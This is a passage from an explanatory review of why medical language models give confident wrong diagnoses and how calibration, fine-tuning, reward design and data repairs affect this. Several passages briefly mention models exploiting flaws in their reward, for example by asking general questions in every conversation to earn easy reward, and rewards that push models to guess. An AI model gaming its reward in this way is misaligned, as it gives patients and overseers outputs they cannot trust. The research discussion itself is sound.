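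Cuayáhuitl and Jang (2026) give an example of the difference in *A Dataset of Robot-Patient and Doctor-Patient Medical Dialogues*. They recorded 111 hours of practice consultations in which volunteers played patients with dementia, heart failure, shoulder pain or angina. Medical students played the doctors, in some sessions speaking through a robot in the patient's room. They then showed three language models part of a dialogue and asked them to assign a probability to each of 20 options for the doctor's next sentence. The table covers 1,062 of these tests, all on transcripts typed by people.

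| Model | Correct | AUROC | ECE | Overlap of confidence when right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63% | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71% | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.73 |

An overlap of 1 would mean that a model's confidence had the same distribution for right and wrong choices. Claude Sonnet 4 had a low ECE, but its confidence was a poor guide to which choices were wrong. Cuayáhuitl and Jang conclude that all three models were highly overconfident and that their confidence in wrong choices most needs improvement. The models were choosing a doctor's next sentence, though, not a diagnosis. The 19 wrong options were random sentences from the dataset, and some may have been sensible things to say.

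### Asking the same question many times

Kalai and colleagues asked an open model for the birthday of one of their paper's authors, and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), then 15 June, then 1 January, all of them wrong. Any one of these dates could pass for a remembered fact to someone who hadn't seen the others.

The same comparison would reveal the cough model's inconsistency, because the chance that ten replies all name the same disease is 0.7¹⁰ + 0.3¹⁰, or about 3%. The comparison works only if the software draws the replies at random.

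Counting different wordings as different answers would exaggerate the disagreement among a model's answers, since "This is pneumonia" and "You've got pneumonia" mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, avoided this by grouping answers by meaning. They drew ten answers to each question, used a language model to check which answers implied each other, and put those in the same group. They then calculated the entropy across the groups, so a question whose answers all mean the same thing scores zero. Three answers of pneumonia and seven answers of a cold would score 0.88 bits.

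Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted mistakes with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true. Semantic entropy detects answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next, but not mistakes the model makes every time.

*Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health* (Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on 1,670 questions from a British specialist exam, using ten GPT-4o answers to each. The method's AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.62 for perplexity, a measure based on token probabilities. On 105 questions that specialists marked, its AUROC was 0.97. The grouping step succeeded for only 30% of the questions, but incomplete groups still provided useful information.

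In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) used a simplified version of semantic entropy that needs only the models' answers. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 the same 706 questions about medical images, 15 times each, and discarded questions where a model's answers had an entropy above 0.3. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% to 76.3%, but only 334 questions remained. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose by 13.5 percentage points, with 499 questions remaining.

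Much of that gain came from dropping hard kinds of question. In the larger of the two image sets, the filter kept 114 of GPT-4o's 125 questions about the type of scan but only 11 of the 125 about what was abnormal. This change in the mix would have produced about two thirds of GPT-4o's gain on that set even if its accuracy within each kind of question had stayed the same. For GPT-4.1, the filter kept 31 questions about abnormalities because the model answered them consistently, but only about 10% of those answers were right.

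The filter would also let the cough diagnosis through. Wienholt and colleagues calculated entropy with base-10 logarithms, so a 30–70 split between two diagnoses scores 0.27, and an even split scores only about 0.30. A threshold that works for questions with many possible answers can therefore miss uncertainty between two. *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (2026) also notes that the simplified measure generally underestimates uncertainty.

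These medical tests gave the models the whole question or image. Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026), in *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*, instead withheld symptoms needed for an exact diagnosis. They gave five models two such cases, both from computer-generated patients, 500 times each. The first patient had a viral throat infection, and several setups answered "acute tonsillitis" all 500 times. The second had ischaemic heart disease, in which the heart gets too little blood. When asked directly, GPT-5.5 gave 5 different diagnoses for this patient and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 15.

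Repeated sampling therefore exposed the missing information in one case and hid it in the other. Two cases are too few to tell which outcome is more common, but they show that agreement among samples doesn't prove a model had enough evidence.

### Taking evidence away from a case

The most direct way to test whether confidence depends on evidence is to remove some of it. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, did this with 200 emergency admissions for four abdominal diseases and about 200 cases from American medical exams. They divided each case into the patient's history, the physical examination, imaging and other tests. They then gave three Qwen models and Kimi K2.6 the history with different combinations of the rest.

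The researchers had each model answer every version ten times to measure its success rate. They also asked it whether the information was enough to answer correctly, and recorded the probability it gave to "answer" rather than "seek more information". This measure comes from token probabilities, but it concerns whether the evidence is sufficient, not any particular diagnosis.

One case was a two-day-old boy with a swollen abdomen who was vomiting bile and had not passed stool. He had Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells, and only a biopsy could confirm it. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B.

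| Evidence shown | Right answers out of ten | Confidence that it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| History | 2 | 96% |
| History and physical examination | 4 | 99% |
| History and X-ray | 4 | 99% |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 10 | 100% |
| Everything | 10 | 100% |

When the model was given only the history, its success rate fell by 80 points but its confidence fell by only 4. After Li and colleagues trained the model to predict its own success rate, its confidence was about 50% without the biopsy and 97% with it. The text therefore contained enough clues to distinguish the two cases, but the original model hardly used them.

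They chose this case as an illustration, and the overall results are less extreme. For each pair of versions of a case, they compared how much confidence and success changed as evidence was added. On the exam cases, the correlation between the two changes was 0.37 to 0.45 for the four untrained models, and lower, 0.29 to 0.37, when the models stated their confidence as a number. So confidence tended to fall when important evidence was missing, but it matched changes in accuracy only loosely.

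A model can pass an ordinary calibration test even if its confidence ignores whether it has the examination findings. Suppose half the cases include the findings, and the model is right 90% of the time with them and 30% of the time without them. If it reports 60% confidence every time, its expected calibration error is zero. Li and colleagues prove that the squared error in a model's confidence splits into two parts. One comes from misjudging how hard each case is on average, and the other from failing to adjust as the evidence for that case changes.

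In the same study, untrained confidence could also respond to the amount of evidence instead of its importance. Some general-knowledge questions required three linked paragraphs from Wikipedia. When a model was given only the first two, its average confidence was 71% and its success rate was 6%. A longer message from the patient with the cough could likewise make a model more confident without revealing anything about the chest.

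Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested five models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They first added warnings to the prompts, the strongest of which said that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis. GPT-5's average stated confidence fell from 81% to 80%, and Mistral 7B's from 99% to 97%. The warnings removed no information from the questions and accuracy barely changed, so a well-calibrated model should also have kept roughly the same confidence, though the researchers count this as a failure to respond to uncertainty. Mistral was overconfident with or without the warnings, because it answered only half the questions correctly.

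They then replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5's confidence fell to 69%, but it chose the new option only 19% of the time. GPT-4o's confidence fell from 91% to 86%, and it chose the new option 38% of the time. As in Handler and colleagues' test, the change removed the correct option but left the information about the patient intact.

Stated confidence and token probability differed most in Llama 3 8B. When the correct option was removed, the model's stated confidence averaged 97%, while the token probability of the option it chose averaged 28%, close to the 25% of an even split among four options. Hidden context should produce this pattern, but the researchers hadn't trained the model on consultation logs, so the pattern alone doesn't establish the cause.

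All these tests measured numerical confidence, although the theory makes a firmer prediction about wording. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) proposes a way to test wording, by placing a model's confidence phrases on a scale and checking whether they become more cautious as researchers remove types of patient data.

### What fine-tuning does to calibration

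Supervised fine-tuning often improves the calibration of token probabilities, while reinforcement learning tends to damage it. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B on the same seven tasks with different methods. Supervised fine-tuning cut the average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised the AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. Reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization both made confidence less reliable.

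Their explanation, like the averaging argument, is that supervised fine-tuning matches the frequencies in the data. But reinforcement learning rewards a model for choosing the answer that scores best, so training can keep adding probability to an answer that is only slightly better than the alternatives. If developers rewarded the cough model for correct diagnoses, it would learn to say "a cold" to everyone. Its token probability for a cold would approach 100%, but it would be right only 70% of the time. This could also explain how a finished chat model can give the same wrong diagnosis 500 times.

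*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports a similar contrast between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning reduced expected calibration error (ECE) to about 7% on one task and 4% on another. Reinforcement learning produced models that were about 3% more accurate but still extremely overconfident.

Both experiments had favourable conditions for supervised fine-tuning. In the second, the model only had to predict a single label. Xie and colleagues measured confidence on mathematics and trivia by having the model judge whether an answer was correct, and their training data included practice at this. The training answers for those tasks were correct ones that the model itself had written, so they didn't depend on any knowledge the model lacked.

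Results are less consistent when models write longer answers. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tests six models and twelve ways of scoring confidence on translation, reading comprehension and mathematics. Fine-tuning made the scores worse at ranking good answers above bad ones in 112 of 216 combinations, and better in 104. Scores based on token probabilities tended to become overconfident, while those based on agreement tended to become underconfident. Before fine-tuning, one model gave a confidence of 0.39 to the correct answer that lightning can strike the same place twice. Afterwards, it gave 0.70 to the claim that lightning never does.

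The medical evidence doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning on calibration. *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 44% for a medical version of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, and 28% for Molmo, a general-purpose model. The paper suggests that fine-tuning on medical data may impair calibration, but the two models differ in many other ways. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) reports that rescaling stated confidence, using cases with known answers, cut ECE on open questions about medical images from 0.419 to about 0.04. This rescaling corrects general overconfidence, but it can't identify which patients' cases lack the deciding evidence.

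No published study appears to have fine-tuned models on answers written with and without hidden evidence and then compared how well their stated confidence matched their accuracy. The closest are the mathematics experiments, in which models trained on solution-guided answers lost many of their uncertainty words. A low expected calibration error (ECE) for token probabilities after fine-tuning would not count against the hidden-context explanation, because the averaging argument predicts it. Researchers would also need to measure the confidence expressed in the models' wording.

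### Unfamiliar facts and rewards for guessing

Models can also learn to make confident mistakes from training answers that contain facts they don't know. Kang, Wallace and colleagues explain this with an argument similar to the averaging one in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). If a model can't use a question to predict the reply, it can still lower its loss by matching each reply's probability to its frequency among the unfamiliar training examples. They call this a "blind guess" and expect the model to fall back on it for other unfamiliar questions.

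To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one version of the data, the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. As the test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards 50% B and 50% C.

They then trained a model on trivia after changing the answers to unfamiliar questions to "I don't know". The model gave that answer more often as questions became less familiar. Another model was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but for randomly chosen questions, and it gave that answer about as often for familiar questions as for unfamiliar ones.

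*Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) links poor calibration to training examples the model already knows, and better calibration to unknown ones. One possible reason is that training keeps raising the probability of known answers after accuracy has stopped improving. This is compatible with the findings of Kang and colleagues, who studied which answers a model falls back on rather than its calibration error.

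Kalai and colleagues attribute guessing partly to the tests that developers tune their models for. They point out that most of these tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, answering "This is a cold" earns an average of 0.7 points per patient, while asking for an examination earns nothing.

Kang and colleagues showed how strongly scoring affects whether a model guesses or abstains. They trained models with reinforcement learning, giving 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, but increasingly abstained when abstaining scored 0. Under the second rule, guessing raises the expected score only if the guess has more than a 60% chance of being right.

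Each cause should leave a different pattern of mistakes in a model trained in only that way.

| Cause | Where confident mistakes should concentrate | Repeated answers to one case | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden context | Cases that turn on an examination, image or old record, even for common diseases | Split in the same proportions as the doctors' diagnoses | Adding the missing findings to the training text |
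| Unfamiliar facts | Rare diseases and little-known drugs | Spread across the replies given to unfamiliar training examples | Training on facts the model already knows |
| Rewards for guessing | Any case where a guess might be right | Mostly the single likeliest answer | Giving credit for abstaining or asking |

The 500 identical diagnoses of tonsillitis look more like a result of rewards than imitation. But commercial chat models are trained in several stages, and a later one can hide the pattern left by an earlier one. A cleaner test would be to fine-tune a pretrained model, without any reinforcement learning, on consultation logs that contain only medical facts the model can already recall. If it still made confident mistakes about the patient with the cough, researchers could add a textbook page on pneumonia to the prompt in one set of trials and the doctor's stethoscope findings in another.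 If hidden context caused the mistakes, only the findings should help.

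## Repairing the data and the training method

If a clinic kept notes of what its doctors heard in patients' lungs, a developer can add notes such as "crackling, right lung" to the model's input and train on the same replies. The model can then learn to diagnose pneumonia when the notes mention crackling. Similar additions reduced false comparisons in the radiology experiments.

Most consultation logs lack such notes. The methods that purify an informed teacher's guidance in mathematics don't solve this problem, because they also require the hidden fact. Developers have therefore tried inventing the missing context, rewriting the replies, collecting new replies and changing what training rewards.

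### Writing in what the doctor knew

Google's researchers had transcripts of follow-up visits that left out what had happened at earlier visits. According to *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, they gave each dialogue to Gemini 1.5 Pro and asked it to list everything the doctor seemed to know before the patient mentioned it. They put that list in the instructions when they fine-tuned AMIE on the dialogue. For example, if a doctor opened with "Is the new inhaler helping?", the list might include the patient's recent start on an inhaler.

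If the doctor seemed to know nothing, Gemini had to write that. This could help a model learn to ask new patients basic questions and to use returning patients' records, just as marking phone visits would help in the cough log.

But Gemini worked backwards from what the doctor said, so its lists may fit the diagnoses more neatly than real records do. Suppose doctors hear crackles in 300 patients, then diagnose pneumonia in 240 of them and bronchitis in the other 60. A model that reads only the dialogues might invent crackles for every patient with pneumonia and a clear chest for everyone else. The training data would pair crackles with pneumonia every time, although the doctors made that diagnosis in only 80% of such cases. A model trained on this data would learn to use the record, but it would give too much weight to crackles.

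The prompt also asked only about what the doctor knew before the conversation. It wouldn't recover crackles that the doctor heard during the visit.

For other training dialogues, the researchers had Gemini write a description of the patient, then an outline of each visit, and finally the conversation. They placed test results and other reports between the visits, where AMIE could read them during training, so the evidence came before the conclusion, as in a real case. But Gemini knew the patient's disease when it wrote the conversation, so it could have the doctor guess the diagnosis too easily. One automatic check therefore tested whether the doctor could have inferred the diagnosis from what the patient said.

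In a trial with 100 scripted cases, each played over three visits, specialists rated AMIE's plans at least as highly as those of 21 primary care doctors. At the second visit, they judged its recommended treatments appropriate in 85% of cases, compared with 71% for the doctors. The trial tested the whole system, which also kept a running summary of each patient, so it can't show how much the invented lists contributed.

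Researchers could test this directly with visits that have real notes. They would train one copy of a model on the real notes and another on notes a second model inferred from the dialogue. Then they would change one finding in a new patient's record and compare how much each copy's diagnosis changed.

### Deleting the examination but keeping the diagnosis

An older approach is to rewrite the replies. In *DISC-MedLLM*, Bao, Chen and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 to rewrite the doctors' replies in 420,000 Chinese consultations, 400,000 of them from MedDialog. They instructed it to keep the key information, add explanations and make the wording more consistent. They also told it to rewrite or remove anything an AI doctor shouldn't say, such as a remark about viewing an image or a request to book an appointment.

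These rules can keep an expert's conclusion while removing the evidence that the expert saw something missing from the text. In the MedDialog consultation about a baby's red eyelids, they would keep the diagnosis of blepharitis but drop the remark that the picture wasn't clear, so a developer reading the new version would have no reason to suspect there had been a picture.

The same thing could happen in the cough case. Suppose the doctor says, "Let me listen to your chest. I can hear crackling, so this is pneumonia." A search for "listen" or "crackling" would find this reply, but would miss it once it had been rewritten as "This is pneumonia." A model trained on the original might claim to hear crackling, which would at least alert a patient who knows that nobody has listened to their chest. A model trained on the rewritten reply would give the diagnosis without that warning.

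The rule about appointments could also delete the safest reply in the log, "Come in and let me listen to your chest."

Bao and colleagues tested their model on exam questions and in conversations where GPT-3.5 played the patient. It answered more exam questions correctly than a medical model of the same size, and GPT-4 rated it above GPT-3.5 overall in conversation. GPT-4 scored the model on how actively it sought information and on its accuracy, helpfulness and language. None of these scores specifically measured whether the conversation contained enough evidence for the diagnosis.

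Google's 2025 instructions for AMIE carry a similar risk. Because AMIE consults by text, Google told Gemini to remove physical examinations from real transcripts but keep the clinically relevant details and any diagnoses. In some cases, the patient could mention the physical finding instead, or the doctor could ask the patient to check for it at home. This safeguard puts the evidence back into the conversation, but it would work for a swollen ankle and not for lung crackles, which doctors listen for with a stethoscope.

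The researchers also screened synthetic dialogues for doctors who mentioned things that nobody could infer from the conversation. But the screening instructions allowed any reasonable guess based on what the patient had said. If a patient reported a cough and fever, "This is pneumonia" might well pass, even though it sounds certain.

A safer rewrite would change the conclusion as well as the examination, so that the reply becomes "This could be pneumonia, so someone needs to listen to your chest." This kind of cleaning helped with hospital discharge instructions, but it depends on recognising which conclusions lack support, and a model trained on thousands of examples that pair a cough with pneumonia may not do this well.

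### Experts who see only what the model sees

Developers can also collect new replies from doctors who receive only the patient's message. If all of them ask for a chest examination, a model that imitates them will ask too.

Mixing the new replies with the old ones would weaken their effect. Suppose a developer adds 1,000 requests for an examination to the original 1,000 visits without labeling the two groups. The model that best imitated this mixture would ask for an examination half the time, diagnose pneumonia 15% of the time and diagnose a cold 35% of the time. The developer would have to remove the old replies or label the two groups.

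*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) tested how hiding information from a demonstrator affects a robot that learns from the demonstrations. People steered a robot arm to fit a peg into a matching hole, using images from cameras on the arm. Some saw clear images, and others saw images with the hole's shape masked or with random noise added. The robot always trained on the clear images. The table shows its results on two new shapes after it trained on a square and a star.

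| What the demonstrator saw | Demonstrator's success | Robot's success, plus sign | Robot's success, ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 100% | 20% | 17% |
| Moderate noise | 96% | 96% | 79% |
| More noise | 95% | 58% | 62% |
| Severe noise | 58% | 21% | 54% |
| Hole's shape masked | 100% | 100% | 96% |

When demonstrators couldn't see the hole's shape, they had to feel their way in, and the robot learned to do the same. Those who could see it went straight to the right position, which taught the robot little about unfamiliar shapes. In a maze game, players who saw only their immediate surroundings also produced better training data. The model trained on ordinary demonstrations still did worse when given more than twice as many of them to match the total number of steps.

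Zisselman and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how far the learner falls short of the best possible performance. One part of that limit grows with

$$\sqrt{I/m}$$

where $I$ measures how much the demonstrator relies on information about the particular task and $m$ is the number of tasks demonstrated. Cutting $I$ to a quarter halves this part, as would demonstrating four times as many tasks.

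In these experiments the learner saw more than the demonstrator, whereas a model trained on a consultation log sees less than the doctor did. The experiments still show that hiding information from an expert can produce behaviour that is more useful to copy, but the expert needs another way to get the information. The robot's operators could try another angle, and a doctor would need a patient or actor who can answer questions. When the noise was severe, people could not do the task reliably, and the robot copied their poor performance.

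Doctors who communicate only by text can also jump to conclusions, as the HealthCareMagic doctor did with "This is probably Multi Infarct Dementia". The choice of conversations also matters, because Lim and colleagues' typed interviews improved a model's questions only when the researchers balanced the lengths of the interviews.

To teach a model to recover from its own mistakes, an expert has to correct conversations that the model has already begun, as in on-policy training. New replies to opening messages don't teach this. *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer) describes a simple way to make such corrections for programming agents. The student model starts a task, and a stronger model takes over partway through and finishes it. Developers then fine-tune the student only on the stronger model's part.

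Adding these corrections to ordinary expert demonstrations worked best. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored several percentage points higher than strong models trained on demonstrations alone. Training the student on its own unaided attempts often made it worse, even though the researchers kept only attempts that passed every software test. Some of those attempts showed bad habits, such as reading files unnecessarily.

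In the cough case, the model might write "I hear crackling", and a doctor would take over with "I can't hear your chest from here, so please see someone who can listen to it." The doctor must have only the text, because one who had examined the patient might continue with "This is pneumonia", which would put the hidden context back into the data. Keeping only conversations that ended in the right diagnosis wouldn't solve this either, since "This is a cold" would be right for 700 of the 1,000 patients and those conversations would be kept.

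AMIE's developers did collect some expert feedback on model replies. In 470 comparisons, raters chose between a reply from AMIE and one from Gemini 1.5 Pro, and their choices helped train a reward model, which scores replies during reinforcement learning. But the raters also saw a description of the case. A rater who knows that the patient has pneumonia may prefer the reply that names it, even if the conversation doesn't yet justify that diagnosis.

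### Learning from logs which questions to ask

Collecting new conversations is expensive, and companies already have large logs. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded in Reality*, use those logs to reward a model for seeking the same information as the expert, even if it asks in a different order. Their method, Learn-to-Ask, works through each recorded conversation in five steps:

1. Stop the conversation at one of the expert's turns.
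2. Have a language model read the rest and list the important new facts that the patient goes on to reveal.
3. If the list contains anything, set the correct decision to "continue". If it's empty, set it to "stop".
4. Have the model in training write several possible replies, each with a decision to continue or stop.
5. Score the replies and make the better ones more likely.

The score is

$$R = R_s(1 + \beta R_a) + \Omega$$

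where $R_s$ is 1 if the decision to continue or stop is correct and 0 otherwise. $R_a$ is 1 if the question aims precisely at a fact on the list, 0.5 if it is relevant but less precise, and 0 if it is irrelevant. The number $\beta$ sets how much good questions count, and $\Omega$ covers matters such as format and length.

Suppose the patient with the cough later reveals that it hurts to breathe in. With $\beta$ set to 1 and $\Omega$ left out, asking about that pain scores 2, a vaguer question about the cough scores 1.5, an irrelevant question scores 1, and stopping scores 0. Because $R_s$ multiplies the rest, the model gets no credit for a good question it asks after it should have stopped.

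Wei and colleagues trained models on 1,600 conversations between pharmacists and patients and tested them on another 400. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Questions aimed precisely at a missing fact | Correctly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 16% |
| Fine-tuning on the pharmacists' words | 8% | 74% |
| Preference training | 5% | 36% |
| Learn-to-Ask | 41% | 93% |

Fine-tuning taught the model when to stop asking questions but made the questions worse. Learn-to-Ask improved both the timing and the questions, and did the same for a 32-billion-parameter model. The test gave Learn-to-Ask an advantage because it measured the same qualities that Learn-to-Ask's training rewarded. The test also didn't measure whether patients got the right medicine.

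The 32-billion-parameter version now runs in an online service that recommends over-the-counter medicines to thousands of users a day. The company trained it on more than 100 times as much data and ran a four-week live test. The model gathered complete information in 93% of conversations, and 88% of its questions were good by the company's standards. Conversations led to a purchase 1.87 times as often as in historical data from a human-staffed service. Wei and colleagues describe the results as better than those of human experts, but a purchase doesn't show that the advice was right, because a model could also increase purchases by recommending medicine to people who didn't need any.

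The method also copies the experts' omissions. The pharmacists usually finished within three to five turns, so the model learned to be brief too. Wei and colleagues suggest penalising conversations that end without an essential safety question, such as one about allergies, even if the expert never asked it. They also keep very general facts, such as whether a patient is pregnant, off the target list, because the model might otherwise ask about them in every conversation to earn easy reward. However, leaving out these facts could discourage a question that matters before someone takes a drug.

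Learn-to-Ask suits pharmacists who learn about a case by asking questions, but it could make the problem worse in logs of clinic visits, where doctors learn by examining the patient. Its list contains only facts that the patient states. In the cough log, the doctor listens to the chest silently and then gives the diagnosis, so the list is empty and "stop" is scored as the correct decision. A model that asked for a chest examination would score 0 for continuing.

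### Rewarding accurate confidence

Gao argued that reinforcement learning could correct the overconfidence left by behaviour cloning. An agent that is consistently too sure or too unsure makes worse decisions and earns less reward, so training should push it towards calibration. Gao also warned that a model may exploit flaws in the reward, and that cloning followed by reinforcement learning could have the problems of either method, both or neither. One proposed remedy was a penalty that is small for changes to the model's confidence and large for any other change.

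Gao's argument holds only if the reward depends on confidence, so rewarding correct diagnoses isn't enough. A better reward uses a proper scoring rule, which gives a model its best average score when it states the true probability.

Suppose the model outputs "a cold" with a stated confidence $q$. The Brier penalty is $(q-1)^2$ if the answer is right and $q^2$ if it is wrong. The table compares this with the absolute error, which is $1-q$ if the answer is right and $q$ if it is wrong, when 70% of the patients have a cold.

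| Stated confidence | Average Brier penalty | Average plain-distance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The Brier penalty is lowest at the true figure of 70%, whereas the plain distance is lowest at 100% and so would teach the model to overstate its confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that two recently proposed rewards aren't proper scoring rules, so they don't necessarily encourage calibration.

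The most relevant medical experiment uses a proper scoring rule and lets the system request examinations. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses hospital records from 2,400 patients with one of four abdominal diseases. Its system, LA-CDM, starts with the patient's history. One part proposes a diagnosis with a confidence level, and another decides whether to accept a diagnosis or request more evidence, such as a physical examination, a blood test or a scan.

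They rewarded the model's confidence $q$ using the logarithmic scoring rule, which gives $\log q$ for a right answer and $\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one. A separate reward favoured correct final diagnoses and cheaper tests. Training reduced the expected calibration error of the proposed diagnoses from 0.069 to 0.037. Average accuracy across the four diseases rose from 64.5% to 81.3%, and the average cost of tests fell from $1,522 to $1,296. A model that received every available result from the start reached 92.8% accuracy, at a cost of $3,793.

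LA-CDM could learn to ask for a physical examination because the dataset included examination notes for every patient. Results from other tests were available only if the patient's doctors had ordered them, so the model couldn't learn how useful a skipped test would have been. Every patient also had one of the four diseases the model could choose from, which makes both diagnosis and calibration much easier than in an open conversation.

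Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) used the same scoring rule to teach Google's MedGemma to rate its confidence in its own X-ray reports from 0 to 10. Their method, ConRad, described in *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, applies the training loss only to the words that state the confidence, which resembles the penalty Gao proposed. The expected calibration error for whole reports fell from 0.642 to 0.106, while report quality hardly changed. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct scores reduced the error only to 0.206. When the model rated each sentence separately, ConRad reduced the error from 0.438 to 0.239.

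A radiologist could use these confidence ratings to decide what to check first, but even the highest ratings weren't very reliable. The model gave 10 out of 10 to only 53 of 6,317 sentences, and the reference reports supported about 64% of those 53. In a small check of 50 reports, the model's confidence correlated only weakly with clinicians' ratings.

Another problem arises when the reference report depends on context the model wasn't given. If the radiologist wrote "unchanged" after comparing the X-ray with an earlier one, the model's guess of "unchanged" counts as correct. The model learns from the reward how often such guesses match the report, but not that it had no earlier scan to compare.

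Stating several possible diagnoses may help more than stating one with a confidence. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give three diagnoses, each with its own confidence, for patients with incomplete information. In one example, the model gave tuberculosis 40%, and pneumonia and bronchitis 30% each. On average, it named 0.77 correct diagnoses per patient, compared with 0.65 when a model trained to give one diagnosis answered three times. But its first choice was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-diagnosis model. For the patient with the cough, the ideal list would be a cold at 70% and pneumonia at 30%, so the patient would at least learn about the more serious possibility.

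Outside medicine, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested calibration training with missing evidence by training a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that needed two paragraphs to answer, with one or both paragraphs removed in two thirds of cases. The model trained only to be right reached 63.0% accuracy and an expected calibration error of 0.37. Adding the Brier penalty left accuracy nearly unchanged at 62.1% and reduced the error to 0.03. On six other sets of questions, the penalty reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still large.

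Their reward is 1 for a correct answer minus the Brier penalty. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states that probability, the average reward is

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

"A cold, 70%" therefore scores 0.49 and "pneumonia, 30%" scores 0.09, so the reward favors the likelier diagnosis. The logarithmic rule can instead favor a wrong answer. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would score about -0.19 (0.5 minus 0.69), while an absurd answer stated with 0% confidence would score 0. ConRad avoids this problem by leaving the report itself out of the loss.

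The Brier penalty may not always be necessary. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds rewards based on how much risk of error a user will tolerate, and finds that removing the Brier penalty then does little harm or even helps.

Even a perfectly calibrated model would give all 1,000 patients a 70% chance of having a cold, and the 300 with pneumonia would still need an examination. The reward therefore also has to encourage the model to ask for more information. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) proposes rewarding the model for choosing examinations that fit the suspected diseases and for ranking the right disease first. It also includes a penalty for exploiting the reward, the risk that Gao described.

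All these methods need cases with known answers. If a developer uses the doctor's diagnosis as the answer, the model learns how likely it is to agree with the doctor, including when the doctor is wrong.

### Comparing the repairs

| Repair | What it needs | Evidence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the real record to the input | Stored notes, scans or test results | About 40–50% fewer false comparisons in radiology | Facts that nobody recorded stay hidden |
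| Infer the missing record | Dialogues that hint at what the doctor knew | AMIE did well, but its trial didn't isolate this step | Invented findings fit the diagnosis too neatly |
| Rewrite unsupported conclusions | Someone who can recognise them | About 40% fewer unsupported statements in discharge instructions | Deleting only the evidence hides the gap |
| Collect text-only answers and corrections | Experts' time, and patients or actors who can answer | Large gains for a robot, smaller ones for programming agents | Experts may still guess, and old replies may dilute the new ones |
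| Reward the questions in a log | Long conversations in which experts asked for what they needed | Precise questions rose from 13% to 41% | A silent examination teaches the model to stop |
| Reward accurate confidence | Cases with known answers | Calibration error fell from 0.642 to 0.106 for X-ray reports | The model may state its doubt without asking for evidence |
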